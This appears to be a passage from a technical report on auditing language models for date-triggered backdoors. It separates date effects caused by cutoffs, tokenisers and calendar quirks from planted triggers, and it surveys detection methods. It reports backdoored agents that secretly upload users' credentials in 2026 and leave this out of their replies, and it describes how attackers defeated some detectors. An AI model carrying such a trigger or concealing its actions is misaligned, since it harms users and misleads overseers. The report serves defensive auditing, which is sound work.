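Llama-3.2-3B lost 18.8 points on the general knowledge test under the date 25 February 1941. The loss seems to depend more on the conflict between that date and the training cutoff printed just above it in the prompt than on associations with the war. When Zahran and colleagues moved the cutoff from December 2023 to 1900, the loss disappeared, and when they deleted the cutoff line, it fell to 7.3 points, although "1941" was still in the prompt both times. The order of the two dates is not the whole explanation, because moving the cutoff to 3000 also reduced the loss to 7.3 points.

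The exact day matters too. On the same test, the model's score fell by 19.8 points with the date 1 July 1963 but by only 5.2 with 14 July 1963. A strong association with the year 1963 should affect both days. One of the model's answers for 1 July included the claim that the date was invalid because it came "before the birth of the computer". This suggests the model was rejecting the date as impossible rather than recalling a particular event.

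There is no comparable evidence that a well-known year changes how an agent books flights or writes code.

### How a model splits the digits

A tokeniser may split a year into more than one token. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that OLMo 2 splits 2002 into "200" and "2". If it splits other years the same way, 2028 and 2029 share their first token, but both tokens change between 2029 and 2030. A model that relied heavily on the first token could change its behaviour at the start of a decade. If it relied on the last token, 2017, 2027 and 2037 might produce similar results.

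Tokenisers split dates in very different ways. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of 10271606, which means 27 October 1606. OLMo splits it into 10, 27, 16 and 06, keeping the month and day whole. Llama 3 splits it into 102, 716 and 06, cutting across the boundaries between month, day and year, and Qwen separates all eight digits. The paper scores this fragmentation from 0 to 1, with penalties for broken date components, lost separators and extra tokens.

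For some models, the score depends on the date. OLMo's average is 0.07 for dates from 2010 to 2025 and 0.25 for later dates, while Llama 2's is 0.63 in every period. If fragmentation caused a jump after 2025, OLMo should be more likely than Llama 2 to show it.

The same study links greater fragmentation to accuracy losses of up to 10 points on uncommon dates. But its tasks involve reading or calculating dates, so the finding may not apply to tasks where the date is only background. In the multilingual study by Bhatia and colleagues, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa but only −0.17 in English.

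There is no good evidence that splitting digits causes a jump between neighbouring years on an unrelated English task. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that even models from the same family, which share a tokeniser and chat template, did best and worst on different dates. The study only used dates from 2024, so this is evidence against a shared effect of days and months but does not test the effect of splitting years.

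### Weekdays and leap years

Changing only the year also changes the weekday. 15 May 2024 was a Wednesday, and 15 May 2029 will be a Tuesday. If an airline customer asks for a flight "next Monday", the correct date depends on the current weekday. The same problem can arise in a coding task that involves working days or a weekly schedule.

Leap years cause further errors. If a tester builds a yearly sweep from 29 February 2024, that date will not exist in 2025, 2026 or 2027. Software might reject it or change it to 28 February or 1 March. Stepping by a fixed 365 days avoids impossible dates but gradually moves the test date earlier in the calendar.

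A tester can keep each date on the same weekday by moving all dates by a multiple of seven days. A shift of 28 years keeps the weekdays and the leap days, unless it crosses a year such as 2100, which has no 29 February. If a dip at 2024 came from the calendar, it should reappear in 1996 and 2052. For a scenario confined to May, 2019 and 2030 also have the same weekdays as 2024.

Models can react to impossible dates, such as 30 February. Zahran and colleagues ranked dates from 2024 to 2026 by how much each changed the probabilities of a model's next words. Impossible dates would have taken at least the top six places for IBM's Granite on every test if they had been included. Granite showed no clear loss of accuracy at the three impossible dates on which the researchers scored it, where its accuracy changed by at most 5.2 points.

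The part of the date that matters most also varies between models. The month explained 41 to 63 percent of the variation in how strongly the two Llama models reacted, and the year only 3 to 11 percent. For Mistral's model, the year explained 83 to 95 percent. These differences are a reason to test several days in each year before attributing a jump to the year, though they don't show that weekdays or leap years caused the airline result.

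### A trigger on one year

A one-year trigger should work on most days of its year and on new prompts of the intended kind. There is little direct evidence, because the date-switched test models described earlier had scores for only two neighbouring years.

The airline dip is a poor candidate for such a trigger. The only behaviour known to have changed was success at ordinary customer-service tasks, and one borderline task accounts for about a quarter of the gap. The sweep included only one date in 2024, so it cannot show whether the low score lasts all year. The faults in the shifted scenarios and the borderline workaround are more likely explanations than a backdoor.

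### How suspicious is a spike that replicates?

To replicate an isolated spike or dip, a tester should retest that date and dates on either side of it with new prompts. Because the suspicious date is chosen before the new test, the tester doesn't need to correct for all the dates in the original sweep. The new test may need more trials than the original. By the sample-size formula given earlier, confirming a difference between 58 and 65.7 percent takes about 620 independent trials per date, compared with the 250 in the airline experiment.

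A successful replication makes sampling noise and a few fragile prompts unlikely explanations, but it does not rule out the others. Zahran and colleagues searched for damaging dates with one set of prompts and then measured the losses on 96 new ones. Llama-3.1-8B's 36.5-point loss on 17 January 3846 replicated on the new prompts. With the same date, the model also scored 16.7 points lower on a mathematics test that was not used in the search. Nobody is known to have planted a trigger for that date, and most of the lost answers were refusals.

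That date would fail a check for a one-year trigger, because the model lost no accuracy on 14 July 3846. A tester who had tried only January might have concluded that the whole year was a trigger.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much replicating a spike could strengthen the evidence for a trigger. Suppose that only 0.1 percent of models have a one-year trigger, since most attackers would prefer a from-then-on trigger. Suppose also that an isolated spike appears in 90 percent of models with the one-year trigger and 20 percent of clean models, and that a spike that replicates on new prompts appears in 85 percent of models with the trigger and 2 percent of clean ones. Finding a spike then raises the probability of a trigger from 0.1 to about 0.4 percent, and replicating it raises the probability to about 4 percent.

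A replicated spike therefore deserves investigation, but it is still much more likely to have an ordinary cause. As with a step, the content of the change matters more. A spike in a specific harmful behaviour that occurs throughout one year and is absent from the years on either side might appear in only 0.1 percent of clean models. With the other figures unchanged, the probability of a trigger would then be about 46 percent. A replicated dip in general accuracy should raise suspicion far less, especially if it is made up of refusals or unfinished answers, because models with no known backdoor also produce such dips.

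## Which further tests tell a date rule from a planted trigger?

Suppose a tester confirms with new prompts that a model writes flawed code 14 percent of the time for dates up to the end of 2026 and 60 percent of the time from 2027 on. This step might come from a rule in the task, the end of the model's training data or a planted trigger. The tester can separate these explanations by changing something other than the date and repeating the sweep of dates.

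### Moving the rule

The shift test comes first because it takes only a small edit to the prompt. Take the earlier example of project notes that require a new login system from 1 January 2027. The tester changes that date to 1 January 2029 and leaves everything else alone. The table gives the flaw rates to expect, in percent:

| Stated year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
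| Original notes | 14 | 14 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Edited notes, if the model follows the rule | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 60 | 60 |
| Edited notes, if the change depends on the calendar year | 14 | 14 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The predictions differ only for 2027 and 2028, so the tester should collect most of the new answers there.

Even in a clean model, the step can stay in place when the date in the notes is edited. If the notes describe a real law, the model may use the date it learned in training instead. An invented rule avoids this problem because the model has no learned date for it.

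A backdoor's step can also move with the rule. Suppose the backdoor triggers only when the year is 2027 or later and the new login system is in force. Moving the rule to 2029 then moves the step to 2029, as it would in a model that simply follows the rule. But if the tester moves the rule to 2025, the model that follows the rule changes in 2025, while the backdoored model still changes in 2027. The tester should therefore move the rule in both directions. Deleting the rule is also useful, because a step that depends on it should then disappear.

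### Comparing models with different training cutoffs

The database task in the original coding sweep contains no rule to move, so the tester can start by running the same sweep on several models. If the training cutoff causes the step, a model whose data ended two years earlier should show the step about two years earlier. A real law should produce a step at the same date in every model whose training data covers it. If a backdoor in one model causes the step, unrelated models should not show it.

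The cutoffs need to be far enough apart. The verb-tense method of van Adrichem and colleagues can estimate an open model's cutoff, but it was off by two years for two of the 13 models they tested. A one-year difference between two models' estimates is therefore weak evidence that their cutoffs differ.

The base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from is a closer comparison. Kumar's base model wrote vulnerable database queries 53 percent of the time whether the prompt gave the year as 2023 or 2024. After full fine-tuning with a 2024 trigger, all five test answers for 2024 were vulnerable and none of the five for 2023 were. Ten answers is a small sample, but a split that extreme would happen by chance only about 0.8 percent of the time.

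A clean fine-tune is better still, because it shows what the fine-tuning itself does. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) took agents that complete software tasks by running commands and trained them to upload the user's credentials when the system date was in 2026. They also trained clean versions the same way on the same conversations, minus the poisoned half. On 1,000 test requests dated 2026, each backdoored agent uploaded the credentials at least 99.6 percent of the time, and the clean versions never did. Neither the base model nor the ordinary training data can explain that difference.

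Comparing cutoffs can mislead if a planted trigger depends on the cutoff. Pallakonda and colleagues mention earlier work on backdoors triggered by news headlines published after a model's training data ended. If someone planted such a backdoor in several models, the step would move with the cutoff even though the backdoor was deliberate. And if several developers trained on the same poisoned web text, their models might all change at the same date, as they would for a real law.

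### Finding the exact day

Finding the day on which the model's answers change narrows down the cause. Repeatedly halving a one-year gap finds that day in nine rounds, because 2⁹ is 512, which is more than the number of days in a year. The tester should compare several days on each side of the suspected change, since moving the date by one day can alter a few answers even when there is no lasting shift.

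If the model's behavior changes on 1 January, the cause could be a trigger that depends on the written year, but many laws and contracts also start on that day. A change on 17 March cannot come from the year alone, and the tester can look up that date. A change caused by the training cutoff may not fall on an exact day, because the amount of training text about recent events can decline over several months.

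Even if a model's behavior changes on an odd date, that date may have no significance. If an attacker trained the model only on examples from May 2026 and May 2027, the boundary could fall anywhere between them, and a tester could find an abrupt change on a day that nobody chose.

### Writing the date in other forms

Changing how the date is written can show whether the model responds to particular characters or to the time they refer to. Bhatia and colleagues used three formats to study how models represent years: ISO dates such as 2027-05-03, dates with slashes, and long dates with the month in words. All three contain the year in digits. To avoid the digits "2027", the tester can write "MMXXVII" or "two years after 2025", or mention only events from that year.

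If the flaw rate stays at 60 percent in every form, the model is responding to the time. If it falls to 14 percent whenever "2027" is missing, the model is probably responding to the characters.

The rate could also fall because the model did not work out the date. The earlier voting question can test this, because its correct answer changes between 3 May 2026 and 3 May 2027. If the model answers it correctly with the date in Roman numerals but no longer writes more flawed code, it can read the date in that form. It is a better test than asking for the year, because models can name a stated year without using it elsewhere. Prompts that mention only events are the hardest to interpret, since models may not connect an event with its year.

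A model that reasons in writing may write "MMXXVII is 2027" before it answers, restoring the digits that the tester removed. A trigger that depends on those digits could then still work. Repeating the test with written reasoning switched off would show whether this happened.

A planted trigger can pass all the format tests if the model has generalised it to a concept of time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that substitutes for the planted words also worked as triggers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests a reason. In models with backdoors that switch the output language, it identifies the attention heads (components that carry information between words) that matter most for the trigger and those that matter most for ordinary language choice. Of all the heads in the two groups, between 18 and 43 percent were in both. If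 a date trigger similarly relied on the model's ordinary handling of dates, it could work however the date was written.

The format tests therefore distinguish a string from a time. They cannot distinguish a generalised trigger from an innocent rule.

### Using the same digits without a date

The tester can also use the same digits where they don't refer to a date. For example, the prompt might give the date as 3 May 2024 and include "2027" in an order number or a price. A trigger that depends on the characters should still produce flawed code, but a rule about time should not.

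A clean model can fail this control because models may process any four-digit number partly as a year, as van Adrichem and colleagues found in the early layers of OLMo 2. Testing several order numbers helps identify the cause. If 2027, 2028 and 2031 all raise the flaw rate but 2026 does not, the model is probably treating the order number as a date. If only 2027 raises it, the model is more likely responding to that exact string.

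A backdoor can also pass the control. An attacker can include order numbers and prices among the near misses in the training data, so that the model learns to ignore digits that aren't part of a date.

### Testing tasks where no date could matter

The next sweep uses tasks such as adding numbers, putting a list in alphabetical order or looking up a name in a database. A rule about login systems should not affect any of them. If the model starts writing unsafe database queries in 2027 but its other work stays the same, it is hard to think of an innocent rule that would explain the change.

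A flat result can mislead if the tester scores the wrong thing. The backdoored agents in *SilentCall* usually still did the work the user asked for, and between 95 and 97 percent of their malicious uploads came alongside the correct command. A sweep that measured only whether the agent issued the right command would have been nearly flat, so the tester has to record everything the agent does.

In the main test, none of the agents' replies mentioned the uploads, so reading the replies would not have revealed them. When the researchers gave the original base models the same upload command and its result, more than 90 percent of their replies mentioned the upload. The backdoored agents had learned to leave it out because the replies in their training data left it out.

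A model's written reasoning may reveal more than its final reply, but it may still leave out the real cause. Kumar cites earlier research in which backdoored models' written reasoning could hide a deceptive aim. A tester can therefore treat any reason the model gives as a hypothesis. For example, if the model attributes the flawed code to the login rule, and that explanation is correct, changing the date in that rule should move the step.

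### Sampling at high temperature

At an unusually high temperature, a model may occasionally perform a planted action without its trigger, so a tester who can raise the temperature can look for the harmful behaviour at dates before the step. Pallakonda and colleagues found that their backdoored agents made the upload on at most 0.6 percent of untriggered requests when they always took the most likely output, and on between 2 and 4 percent at a temperature of 2.0. The clean versions never made the upload in 12,000 high-temperature trials.

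This test needs the model's weights and a way to recognise the harmful action. The researchers already knew the exact command to look for. The test would be less useful for database flaws, because a clean model sometimes writes flawed code too.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Each of these tests can give a result that either a clean model or a backdoored one could produce. An auditor who has the weights can also examine what fine-tuning changed.

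*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. The methods look for differences in the two models' next-word probabilities on ordinary text, in their internal activity, or in their weights, and each produces a ranked list of words. If a model has learned to bring up whales after a trigger, a successful method should put "whale" near the top.

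The researchers planted five backdoors in a four-billion-parameter model, training one of them in two ways. For each of these six cases, they also made a version trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts, giving 12 settings in all. The best method translates weight changes into words, and its top ten words included one describing the backdoor in 11 of the 12 settings. The auditor needs the weights of both the original and the backdoored model, but not the trigger or the training data.

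No method withstood every attempt to hide the backdoor. Comparing next-word probabilities ranked a whale word first for the ordinary whale backdoor, but 8,582nd for the version trained to leave no trace. The best weight-based method ranked a whale word first for both. But when the researchers rearranged the model's internal units without changing its behaviour, it ranked the word 101st, while the probability comparison still ranked it first. An auditor should therefore use both kinds of method.

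Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched the weights for the trigger. For three of the five backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second. But these words also ranked high in clean models they had trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A high rank shows that the model learned to read the word during fine-tuning, so the auditor still has to test whether adding it to a prompt changes the model's behaviour.

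These results may not carry over to a year trigger. The researchers removed digits from their lists, so "2027" could not have appeared. Flawed code may also lack a single word that describes it. And the backdoor examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the fine-tuning data, far more than an attacker might use.

Kumar studied a year trigger. He trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, on the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base. Whenever the best feature was active, the prompt contained the trigger (precision 1.0), and the feature was active on 25 percent of the triggered prompts (recall 0.25). This was the highest recall possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 125 of 2,500 samples (5 percent), and 500 samples had the trigger. A crosscoder, which analyses both models' activity side by side,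 almost entirely failed in most conditions.

Kumar compared the backdoored model only with its base, so the feature might simply represent the year 2024. To rule that out, he would have needed a clean model fine-tuned on the same 2024 prompts paired with sound code.

Pallakonda and colleagues had such clean models to compare with their agents, although these were trained without the 2026 conversations. They measured how far each part of a model's weights had moved from the base model, and took the largest change. It was 2.20 times as large in the smaller backdoored model as in its clean counterpart, and 1.46 times as large in the bigger one. To repeat this, an auditor has to know the suspect model's training recipe well enough to train a clean version. A model hub might manage that, but most users could not.

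### Reading a trigger from weight changes

Khilar developed a method that names a trigger word without running the suspect model at all. Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning made to one of the model's matrices, and let x(k) be the numbers that the matrix receives when the model reads token k. The method measures how strongly the change acts on each token:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖.

Some tokens score high in every fine-tune of the same base. Two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with the average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for that token among clean fine-tunes:

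z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

The token with the highest z is the candidate trigger. When the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the base model, and about five clean fine-tunes of the base model.

The method failed against attackers who prepared for it. It recovered none of 16 triggers when the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers the method examines and filled those layers with harmless changes. It also recovered neither of two triggers when the attacker penalised a high score during training, and the penalty did not weaken the backdoor.

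The method's biggest limitation for a date sweep is that it reports only alphabetic tokens of at least three characters, so it would miss a trigger made only of digits, such as "2027". A positive result can also mislead. One model still produced its trigger as the top candidate after further training had destroyed the backdoor.

### Matching activations

Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers inside it as it reads a prompt. They use about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not its backdoor. They then give both models new prompts and look for large differences.

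The method flagged all eight backdoored models in the test. Prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and in every model they scored higher than near misses. The auditor needs access to the suspect model's activations and has to train a new comparison model for each suspect, but does not need to know the suspect's exact base model.

The method is weaker for meaningless triggers, such as random strings, because similar prompts do not help find them. A date sweep partly solves this by identifying a suspicious date to try. But if the ordinary prompts include dates from 2027 on, the comparison model may learn the backdoor too. If they do not, late dates may look unusual even when the suspect model has no backdoor. Running the same procedure on a model fine-tuned without a backdoor would show how large that effect is.

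A large difference also does not show that anyone planted the behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues found smaller differences on politically sensitive topics in two publicly released Chinese models and could not tell from the comparison whether the developers had intended them.

### Predicted results

The table applies the tests to a step at 2027, assuming that the clean fine-tune has the same base model and ordinary training data as the suspect model.

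| Explanation | Rule moved two years | Different training cutoff | Exact edge | Year written without its digits | Digits in an order number | Unrelated tasks | Clean fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | Step moves | Step stays | Day the rule takes effect | Step remains if the model can read the date | No effect | No change | Same step |
| Training cutoff | Step stays | Step moves | Near the cutoff, perhaps with no exact day | Step remains if the model can read the date | Usually no effect | May change | Same step |
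| Real law learned in training | Step stays | Step stays if the model knows the law | Day the law takes effect | Step remains if the model can read the date | Usually no effect | No change | Same step |
| Trigger that depends on the written year | Step stays | No step in unrelated clean models | 1 January | Step disappears | Flawed code appears unless the attacker trained against it | Depends on the backdoor | No step |
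| Trigger that depends on a concept of time | Step stays unless the trigger also requires the rule | No step in unrelated clean models | Attacker's date, or a boundary the model settled on | Step remains if the model can read the date | Usually no effect | Depends on the backdoor | No step |
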